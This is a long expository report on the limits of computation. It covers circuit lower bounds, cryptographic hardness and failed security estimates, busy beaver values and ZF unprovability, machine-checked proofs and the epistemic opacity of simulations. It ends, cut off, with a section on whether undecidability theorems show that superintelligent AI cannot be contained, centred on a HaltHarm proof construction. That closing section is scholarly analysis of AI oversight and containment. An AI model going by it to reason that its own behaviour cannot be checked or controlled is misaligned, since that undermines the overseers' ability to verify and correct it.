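Each of these sentences is either true or false, so a trivial circuit gives the right answer for any single sentence. The difficulty is in deciding all of them with one circuit. Any circuit with only 10^125 gates must get at least one sentence wrong, though which one may vary between circuits.

Stockmeyer and Meyer also could not show that hard sentences are common. If a circuit is wrong about only a few sentences, adding a table of the correct answers repairs it. This implies that any circuit erring on at most 10^121 sentences needs at least 10^124 gates. But there are about 10^1097 strings of 610 symbols, and Stockmeyer and Meyer call 10^121 an insignificant fraction of the sentences among them. They call the question of how many must be hard "wide open".

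The sentences in the proof all concern f, a function that nobody has any other reason to study. Since the 1990s, engineers have used a program called MONA, which relies on binary decision diagrams, to decide sentences of this logic that arise in checking hardware and software. It often succeeds. The theorem is proved for a definite size, but it covers only the worst case, so a particular sentence of that size may still be feasible to decide.

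The method doesn't extend to most problems that people care about. It works because the logic can describe enormous computations in very short sentences, and factoring, for example, does not seem to allow this. For problems whose solutions are quick to check, Stockmeyer and Meyer reported in 2002 that every known lower bound on unrestricted circuits was at most 3n gates for n input bits. Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang raised the best bound to about 3.1n in 2022. For 3,660 input bits, that is a little over 11,000 gates.

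Theorists can only conjecture that some problems have no circuits of polynomial size, even in a much larger class where a solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Atserias, Buss and Müller proved that a relatively strong formal theory of arithmetic cannot refute this conjecture, and they suggest that this is the best evidence for it so far.

### Ciphers and attackers' budgets

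The security of every online bank login depends on certain finite problems being out of reach, but cryptographers have to rely on this without waiting for a proof. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, and would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding the right key in one year.

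The standard claim of this kind is that an attacker who can perform at most t steps succeeds with probability at most ε. Such claims are about what foreseeable equipment can do, rather than what physics allows. By Bremermann's limit, one gram of matter could in principle try all 2^128 keys in far less than a second.

The number of possible keys sets only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher, because an attacker may find a method much faster than trying every key. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible keys, yet newspaper readers solve such ciphers by hand by looking for common letters and short words. Cryptographers assume that no method of breaking AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, is much faster than trying every key. The best published key-recovery attack on the full cipher, from 2011, takes about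 2^126 steps, roughly a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key.

A cipher can also be insecure even if it uses a problem that is hard in the worst case. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-complete problem: given a list of numbers, find some that add up to a given total. To let the intended recipient read the messages, they started from an easy list, in which each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, and disguised it by multiplying its numbers and taking remainders. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. The general problem is still NP-complete, but the disguised lists were not typical of it.

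### Pseudorandomness

A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random seed into a long string of bits. With a 300-bit seed and a million bits of output, it can produce at most 2^300 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Anyone with unlimited time could recognise its output by trying every seed. Cryptographers call the generator secure if no feasible test can distinguish its output from truly random bits. More exactly, for any test that runs for at most t steps, the probability that it returns "random" may differ by at most ε between the two cases.

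This definition supports treating a finite system as unbounded, within limits. Suppose a weather simulation gave noticeably different results with the generator than with truly random bits. The simulation, together with a check of its result, would then be a test that could tell the two apart. If that test ran within the budget of t steps, it would contradict the assumption that the generator is secure. The programmer can therefore treat the generator as a source of fresh random bits within that budget, with the error limited by ε. The idealisation fails beyond the budget. A generator that stores only 300 bits must repeat itself within 2^300 steps, while a truly random source need not.

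A large number of seeds is necessary, but not sufficient, for a generator's output to be practically indistinguishable from random. In 2008 Luciano Bello discovered that a change to the Debian operating system's encryption software had left only 32,768 possible seeds for keys of a given type on a given kind of machine. The keys looked random, but attackers could list all of them. Even a generator with 2^300 seeds would fail if it printed its seed over and over, because a test could compare the first 300 bits with the next 300.

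Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby published a proof that such generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science.

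### Collisions that no one can name

A *hash function* condenses a file of any length into a fixed number of bits, such as 256, which people use as a fingerprint of the file. Two different files with the same fingerprint form a *collision*. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a fast program that outputs a collision must therefore exist too, since it only has to print two colliding files written into its code. So a secure hash function cannot be defined as one for which no such program exists. However, people may have no way of finding two such files. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* accordingly interprets the claim that a hash function is secure as meaning that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows such a program.

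The usual formal solution is to define a family of hash functions and select one with a random key, since a short program cannot contain a collision for every key. But the hash functions in common use have no key. Rogaway proposes stating each security theorem with an explicit procedure that converts any successful attack on a system into a collision. Anyone who broke the system could then use the procedure to produce a collision, which nobody has yet been able to do.

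In February 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published two PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a widely used hash function with 160-bit outputs. They needed about 2^63 evaluations of the function, whereas the best generic method would take about 2^80. The short program that prints these two files had existed, in the mathematical sense, since the designers fixed SHA-1 in the 1990s, but nobody could write it until 2017. A claim that one fixed question about one fixed finite system is hard to answer must therefore be understood as a claim about what people can find.

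### Estimates that failed

In 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* included a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Reading the message required the factors of a 129-digit number now called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of the cipher's inventors, estimated that finding them would take 40 quadrillion years. A team led by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994, after hundreds of volunteers had run the computation for several months on about 1,600 machines.

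Rivest's figure was too high by a factor of nearly 10^17. Even if each of the 1,600 machines was 10,000 times as fast as a computer of 1977, hardware accounts for a factor of only 16 million. Part of the rest came from better mathematics, especially the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, and part from an error in the estimate. The inventors' own 1978 paper on RSA gave 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit number, using the best method they knew and one operation per microsecond. A 129-digit number is much easier to factor, so 40 quadrillion years was far too long even by the standards of the time. Their recommendation to use 200-digit numbers held up better, since nobody factored the 200-digit number in a later public challenge until 2005.

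SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed much more abruptly. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and in July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected it for another round of study as a possible standard. Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The designers had intended that version to be as hard to break as searching through 2^128 keys. The attack used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about curves, together with extra information that SIKE's users had to reveal. SIKE's security had depended on the difficulty of finding certain maps between elliptic curves, which is still hard, as far as anyone knows, without that extra information.

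A puzzle that Rivest published in 1999 comes close to Wolfram's idea of a process without shortcuts. It starts with the number 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit number N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers seem to be of little use. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of squaring on an ordinary processor. Rivest had needed only a few thousand multiplications to prepare the answer, because he knew the factors of N, which provide a shortcut that apparently nobody else had.

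### RSA-2048 and quantum computers

Much of the internet still relies on RSA with numbers of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. No known method for ordinary computers comes close to factoring such a number. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so whether factoring is out of reach depends on what machines people can build. Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors so often that a long calculation needs many of them to represent each reliable qubit.

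*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that the task would take 20 million physical qubits, assuming that one operation in a thousand goes wrong. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cuts the number to below a million. Later estimates for other kinds of hardware are much lower. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that hold single atoms in place with laser light. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

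| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | superconducting | under 1 million | under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | neutral atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The rows are based on different assumptions about hardware, so they do not measure progress on a single machine. Cain and colleagues also describe machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, but these would need years to factor one number. The lowest figure for cat qubits assumes that one type of error happens only about once a century per qubit, a rate that experiments are far from achieving. If such errors happened about once an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the attack would take about 45,000 qubits. Most of these researchers work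 for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* noted in November 2026 that their work had not yet been peer reviewed.

The algorithm is also still improving, as measured by the number of Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that dominate the calculation. Gidney's 2025 design needed about 6.5 billion. In November 2026, Sharma and Lau reduced this to about 2.55 billion in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), though their design needs more error-corrected qubits. The largest reduction came from looking up values for several primes at once instead of one at a time. The same month, Li, Wang and colleagues used a search guided by large language models to redesign the whole calculation, bringing the total below one billion in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*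 (2026).

All these figures are upper bounds. They show that an attack would be possible with certain resources if the hardware met the assumptions, but they don't rule out an attack that needs fewer, so a new idea can lower the estimate at any time. Low estimates can also be wrong. In late 2022 a team in China claimed that 372 qubits would be enough to break RSA-2048, after factoring a 48-bit number with ten qubits. In Tech Monitor's *Have Chinese scientists really cracked RSA encryption with a quantum computer?*, Ali Kaafarani of the cryptography company PQShield objected that the team had counted qubits and ignored running time. The team had conceded that any quantum speed-up was unclear.

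Existing machines are still far too small for any of the credible attacks. Cain and colleagues report experiments that computed with up to 500 atoms and others that held about 6,100 in place without computing. But data intercepted today may still be sensitive when larger machines exist, so cryptographers have to allow for future attacks.

### A budget, an assumption and a margin

Cryptographers use the same inference as people who call a cell or a cellular automaton effectively unbounded, but they make more of the reasoning explicit. For AES-128, an attacker can run far fewer than 2^128 steps, and cryptographers assume that no attack works much better than trying keys. The cipher also has a safety margin, because it scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, while the known attacks that are much faster than trying keys work only on versions with at most about seven rounds.

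When an assumption fails, cryptographers withdraw the claim. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and advised against using it, and NIST plans to retire SHA-1 by the end of 2030. Nobody has broken RSA-2048, but organizations are already preparing to replace it. According to Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, NIST recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* describes pressure from regulators on banks to replace RSA-2048 by 2035. Users often respond slowly, though. Researchers published collisions for the hash function MD5 in 2004, but about six years later the creators of the Flame malware still exploited that weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate.

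Wolfram claimed that many simple systems are irreducible, but he did not specify how much work a shortcut would have to save, or at what size, for the claim to be false. Even Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions of 240 elementary rules therefore did not clearly count against it.

Cryptographers have advantages that others who make this inference lack. They choose systems for their hardness, and can lengthen a key or replace a cipher when an attack improves. They also offer prizes for attacks, so a cipher that lasts twenty years has withstood a serious search for shortcuts. A biologist has to study the cell as it is, and for most large finite systems, hardly anyone has searched as hard for a shortcut.

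Still, someone could make a claim of the same form about chess. In both the proof for checkers and the claimed proof for Othello, the number of positions searched is close to the total raised to the power of two thirds. If chess followed this pattern, a proof would have to search between 10^27 and 10^33 positions. One could then claim that solving chess is out of reach for anyone who can search at most 10^25, assuming no method will skip a much larger share of positions than these programs did. Two games are weak evidence for such a pattern, but if a program solved a third game by searching fewer positions than the pattern implies, that would be a definite reason to lower the estimate for chess.

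## The difference between unknown, out of reach and unknowable

People who call a large system unknowable often don't say who cannot know it or what methods that person may use, whereas cryptographers who call a key safe say how much computing the attacker can do. Both details matter because the same question may be too hard for a person with pencil and paper, easy for that person with a laptop, and unanswerable for anyone who accepts only one kind of proof.

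### Busy beavers

A Turing machine works on a tape of cells, each of which holds 0 or 1. It reads one cell at a time, and a table specifies what it writes, which way it moves and which of its n states it enters next. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run on a tape of 0s if it eventually halts. The longest run for any machine with n states is the nth *busy beaver number*, S(n). Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine ever halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never stops. No algorithm can tell this for every machine, so none can compute S(n) for every n. Each value is still a fixed whole number, and people have found the first five: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

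Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the length of a run that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the year before. An anonymous contributor called mxdys released a proof of that value in 2024, building on two years of work by an online collaboration. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works.

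There are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine, but many of them differ only in instructions that the machine never uses. The program therefore starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing instruction, and only then tries the ways to fill it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Those that halt are easy to deal with because they all do so within 47,176,870 steps. Most of the others fall into a simple loop, which the program can detect. For nearly all the rest, the program finds a set of configurations that contains the starting one and no halting ones, and that the machine can never leave. Suppose, for example, that whenever a machine reads 0 in state A, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. One such set contains every configuration in state A with only 0s at the head and to its right.

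Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by simulating the machine one step at a time.

The sixth number, S(6), is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the same community, gives a lower bound that mxdys proved in June 2025. The bound can be described with three towers of exponents. The first is a tower of about eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The second has as many 10s as the first tower's value, and the third has as many 10s as the second tower's value. S(6) is larger than the third tower's value. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the 2022 bound has too many decimal digits to write one on each atom in the universe.

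People can prove that such a run ends by finding rules that summarise huge numbers of steps at once. They then need only certain facts about the numbers involved, such as their remainders after division by 3. Similarly, anyone can find the last digit of 7^(7^7), which has almost 700,000 digits. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 7^7 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4, so the answer is 3.

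On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of undecided six-state machines had 608 entries, counting equivalent machines once. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts is a problem in arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8, and each even number n is followed by 3n/2 and each odd n by (3n − 1)/2. A tally starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd one. The first five numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27 and 40, which take the tally to 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7. Antihydra halts if the tally ever falls below zero.

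If the numbers were even or odd at random, like coin tosses, Antihydra would almost certainly never halt. Let q be the chance that the tally ever drops one point below its present value. Either the next toss lowers it by 1, or the toss raises it by 2 and it must then drop by 3, so q = 1/2 + q³/2. The relevant solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In simulations the tally has passed a billion, and raising 0.618 to the power of the tally gives the chance of halting that Blanchard and colleagues report, about 10^-224,394,395. But the sequence is not random, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can predict that a machine will certainly halt even when it has been proved never to halt. The statistical evidence that Antihydra never halts is strong, but it answers the question only for people who do not require a proof.

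Even a full understanding of how a machine works may not settle whether it halts. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used a system based on Google's Gemini models to find compact arithmetic rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis. The system also proved that the rules match each machine's run exactly. Nobody knows whether any of the eleven halts. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative to suppose that such machines lie near the limits of what set theory can prove.

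Nothing so far shows that S(6) is out of reach. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove its value, but they present the prediction as continuing Radó's and Brady's tradition and invite new contributors to try.

### Where the unprovability enters

For some larger n, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, cannot determine the value of S(n). The reason is a program, used in Aaronson's reply to Zeilberger, that lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever. But Gödel proved that a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program runs forever.

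Suppose someone writes this program as a Turing machine with n states, and ZF proves that S(n) = b. ZF can also prove what the machine does in its first b steps, because that is a finite calculation. The machine will not have halted by then, so ZF would prove that it never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent, which is impossible. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) builds on the same mechanism and treats exact busy beaver values as axioms that carry information about consistency.

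The argument applies to every n large enough for such a machine to exist, so people have competed to build small ones. Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published one with 7,910 states in 2016. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record stood at 432 until October 2026, when four improvements in eleven days brought it down to 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the latest machine and used the AI model Claude to formalise the proof about it. The first value that ZF cannot settle therefore lies in the range from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it comes no later than S(20), and later wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether to lower this to S(7), S(8) or S(9).

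S(215) is thus strictly unknowable to an agent who accepts only what ZF proves, however much time and memory that agent has. An agent who adds the axiom that ZF is consistent can prove at once that Reshetnikov's machine never halts, but this alone does not give the value of S(215).

All of this depends on the tape having no end. A machine with n states and a tape of N cells has n × N × 2^N configurations, so it must halt or repeat itself within that many steps. With 215 states and 284 cells, the total is about 2^300, nearly the same as for the 300-bit machine. ZF can prove the exact length of the longest halting run on such a tape by brute-force search, though nobody could write out the proof. For any given tape length, ZF can also prove that Reshetnikov's machine finds no contradiction before it runs out of tape, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers every length.

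The immense lower bound on S(6) disappears in the same way, because a six-state machine with 284 cells that halts must do so in fewer than 2^300 steps. Some questions about a computer with fixed memory may well be out of reach, but the unprovability of S(215) is not evidence that they are.

### Proofs too long to read

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand. They also showed that each arrangement on the list is *reducible*, which means that if every smaller map needs at most four colours, so does any map that contains the arrangement. The smallest counterexample therefore can't exist. A computer checked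 that the arrangements were reducible, and no person could repeat the check by hand in a reasonable time.

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) describes how philosophers responded to the four-colour proof. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko called a proof *surveyable* if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and the four-colour proof fails this test. He argued that mathematicians who accept it are relying on a kind of experiment, running a machine and trusting the output, and that calling the result a theorem therefore changed what counts as a proof. Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed every arrangement with a computer's help, so only the means of checking had changed.

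Tyler Burge gave a different defence in 1998. He argued that when a colleague reports a theorem, a mathematician is normally entitled to believe it unless there is reason for doubt. The mathematician has to hear the report, but the entitlement does not rest on observations of how often the colleague has been right. Burge extended this argument to computers, so that a person who learns a theorem from a machine can know it as they know other mathematics, without treating the output as experimental data. The entitlement is fallible and can lapse.

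Mathematicians had reasons to doubt the original computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Programs contain bugs, and the proof also included hundreds of pages of hand-checked diagrams, in which readers found mistakes. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it, gave up, and published a simpler computer proof of their own in 1997. Under Burge's principle, trusting a machine can be reasonable at first, but the four mathematicians wanted evidence that would hold up against a specific suspicion of error.

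### Proofs that a computer checks

A *proof assistant* provides that kind of evidence. It accepts a proof only if a small core program can confirm that every step follows from the axioms by a fixed set of rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. The proof of S(5) also uses Coq. It first establishes that the programs for deciding whether a machine halts never give a wrong answer, then runs them inside Coq. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

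When Brady proved the value of S(4), his program could not decide some of the machines. He looked through "voluminous printouts" on these and concluded to his own satisfaction that none would ever stop. The Coq proof replaces this inspection and confirms that he was right. It runs to tens of thousands of lines, but a reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only the theorem statement and the definitions behind it, which fill a 121-line file.

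That file is worth checking because, if it defined "halts" wrongly, Coq would correctly verify a different theorem. Readers also have to trust Coq's core and the hardware. Coq experts reviewed the proof to make sure it didn't exploit a bug. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the 58th ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted the paper.

Machine checking has become more important now that AI systems write proofs faster than specialists can referee them. In February 2026 OpenAI released attempts at ten research-level problems, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that they were hard to verify without expert review. In August the company released ten more results with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. Quartz (2026) described them as solutions to ten longstanding problems, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*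 claimed only that each result resolves a problem or makes substantial progress on one.

According to Quartz, the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Even if no step is missing, someone who knows the field still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem and check for added axioms. In October OpenAI published 722 further manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. The company warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

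A theorem with a proof of this sort is known, even if no one has read the proof. Checking the proof by hand is out of reach.

### Opaque to whom?

Scientists who use computer simulations face the same difficulty, usually without a proof assistant. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from two definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009.

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a certain time if the agent does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowledge.
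- It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Both definitions mention an agent, and the first also mentions a time. A program can be opaque to a new member of a research group in January but not in June, after that person has studied it. Suppose a climate simulation performs 10^15 additions. A person who checked one per second would need about 32 million years, so the simulation is essentially opaque to people working by hand. A large modern supercomputer could repeat the additions in less than a second.

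The force of "essentially" depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek rule out the logical sense, because a person checking 10^15 additions involves no contradiction. They take "impossible" to mean beyond what a human being can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, similarly reads the definition as saying that the agent has no realistic way to overcome its limits. Greif also notes that Humphreys had considered the possibility of computer-based science that AI systems could follow and people could not.

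Essential opacity is weaker than it sounds, because Humphreys counts limited memory and speed as part of human nature. On his view, a person with unlimited memory or speed would be a different kind of agent. In this report's terms, the full list of steps is out of reach for an unaided person but may be within reach for the same person with a second computer.

### Disputes over the definition

Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear what the relevant elements are. If they are large, such as the state of the climate on each simulated date, a scientist can look through them all, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by treating the computation as a long argument from the model's assumptions to its results. On their account, the process is opaque if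 the agent cannot access and survey all the steps, and the whole argument is too long to check however someone divides it.

Beisbart considers this still too narrow, because a person can be sure that a result is correct without understanding it. For example, other programs can check every step of the 200-terabyte proof about colouring the numbers up to 7,825, but the proof does not explain why colouring becomes impossible at exactly that number. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. On this view, a proof assistant removes only part of the opacity. Coarse-graining can help with the rest when it yields a description short enough for a person to follow.

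Julian Newman blames programmers for opacity, arguing that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque" because it consists of modules that people can check, correct and replace separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good software engineering also creates opacity, since a well-designed module hides its inner details from its users by design. They also cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody can test all the paths through a large program. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^300 paths.

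Newman's argument is stronger when modules are separate. If each of the 300 branches affects only its own module, 600 tests cover both options of every branch, and nobody needs to test the combinations. When the branches interact, the reply to Newman still holds. Good design also can't explain why a simulation of a well-understood equation produces a surprising storm, so it does little to reduce the kind of opacity that concerns Beisbart.

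San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls Humphreys's first condition "weak" opacity and argues that opacity comes in degrees, which depend closely on how scientists build and use simulations. The person who wrote a module may know most of its workings, while a colleague who calls it from another program knows only what it is for. If opacity has degrees, calling a system opaque is not very informative without specifying how opaque it is and to which users.

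Ramón Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* argues that some opacity in computational methods does not arise from the limits of any agent, so a more capable agent would not remove it. Lost information is the clearest candidate. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. On a supercomputer with many processors, the order of additions can depend on tiny differences in timing. Different orders often give the same total, and then nobody can recover the order from the output alone unless the machine keeps a log. The earlier state of the 300-bit machine is lost in the same way when two states have the same successor. Someone who had recorded the supercomputer's run would still know the order, so even this ignorance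 is relative to an agent.

### Knowledge without a survey

Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can survey a large simulation, but argue that people can still learn from it. They start from Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of *process reliabilism*, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

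Goldman does not require believers to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think that in scientific practice, a researcher who trusts a checking procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and rank verification and validation above it, but they offer no way to measure how much reliability each source contributes.

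*Verification* here means checking that the program solves the model's equations, and scientists can do much of it without following individual steps. Suppose a program uses a numerical method whose error should fall to a quarter each time the time step is halved. A scientist runs it on a problem with a known exact solution, halves the time step twice, and gets errors of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 instead of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005. The scientist then knows that something is wrong with the program or its set-up. This test needs a problem with a known solution, though, and people run simulations mainly for problems without one.

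*Validation* compares results with measurements. Forecasters can do this every day for the weather, but nobody can yet do it for the sea level in 2100. Beisbart also objects that validation doesn't address the question raised by opacity. It tests whether the model fits the world, and a program that solves its equations wrongly can still match the measurements if two errors cancel.

In *robustness analysis*, scientists check whether different models agree. Agreement is good evidence if the models are independent, but models that share code or assumptions can share a mistake. A good record of past results is also imperfect evidence, because it is unclear which past results count. A climate program that reproduced the last century's temperatures belongs to the class of programs that have matched past climates, which has a record, but also to the class of programs that predict climates hotter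 than any that people have measured, which has none. Philosophers call this the *generality problem* for reliabilism, and it also applies to computational reliabilism.

An independent check can expose an error even when nobody has surveyed the computation, as happened in 1992. Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong simulated a simplified two-dimensional magnet using a random number generator with a good reputation. They knew the energy they obtained was wrong by far more than chance could explain, because Lars Onsager had solved the model exactly in 1944. A cruder generator gave better results with the same method. For a magnet without an exact solution, the same error might have gone unnoticed.

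The reliability of a simulation thus depends on the reliability of other things, including its random numbers and the tests themselves. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of dependence ends. It varies by process. The chain for the Coq proof of S(5) ends at a small core program and 121 lines that a person can read, so confidence in the proof extends to all 181,385,789 machines. For a climate simulation, it ends at exact solutions and measurements, and confidence decreases as the simulation moves away from tested conditions.

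Durán's later work extends the theory beyond simulation. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), he and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a medical AI system whose workings nobody can follow, if the system is reliable. They add that whether the doctor ought to act on it also depends on the patient's values and on who bears responsibility. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán describes a reliable algorithm as one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of "reliability indicators". These come from formal methods, performance measures, expert skill and the practices of research communities. The longer list makes the theory more realistic, since people do rely on such things, but it also gives sceptics more to question, because a research community can share bad habits.

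Computational reliabilism therefore rebuts the claim that nobody can know the result of a process that nobody can survey. Showing that a given simulation is reliable still requires evidence about that simulation in the conditions of interest.

### Which kind of ignorance each case supports

| Question | Agent and permitted means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value of S(5), before 2024 | everyone, by any proof | unknown |
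| Value of S(6) | everyone, by any proof | unknown |
| Value of S(215) | anyone limited to proofs in ZF, of any length | unknowable, if ZF is consistent |
| Every step of the S(5) proof or of a large simulation | a person working by hand | out of reach |
| Whether the S(5) proof is correct | a person with a proof assistant | known |
| Sea level in 2100 | a scientist with a well-tested simulation | partly known, with less confidence further from tested conditions |
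| Order of additions in an unlogged run | anyone who sees only the output | unknowable when several orders fit |

The claim about checking by hand needs no difficult lower bound, because the task is by definition to look at every step. Finding out only whether the result is right is a different task, and there may be a shorter way to do it.

The value of S(215) cannot be proved in ZF because the tape is unbounded, and the order of additions is lost because the machine kept no record of it. The difficulty in these two cases, both marked unknowable, therefore does not come from a large number of states. A computer adding just three numbers can lose information this way, but keeping a full log prevents the loss even in a machine with 2^300 states.

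## Do undecidability theorems apply to finite AI systems?

No AI system has the endless tape that makes the value of S(215) unprovable in ZF. Several papers still use theorems about machines with endless tapes to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. These papers usually concern *alignment*, meaning that an AI system does what people intend.

### Rice's theorem

Most of these arguments rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. Whether a program ever outputs the letter X is a semantic property, but whether its description has at most 100 states is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

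The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to decide whether any program halts. Suppose a checker always determines whether a program outputs X on at least one input. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and then prints X. The new program prints X on every input if M halts on w, and prints nothing otherwise. Running the checker on this program would therefore determine whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial semantic property.

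The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that is never wrong because it can answer "don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". The proof also assumes that programs have unlimited memory, since the halting problem is decidable for programs with bounded memory.

### Harm as a halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. It assumes a function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" exactly when running program R on input D would harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), lets the program run if and only if Harm returns "false".

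They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and then ends.

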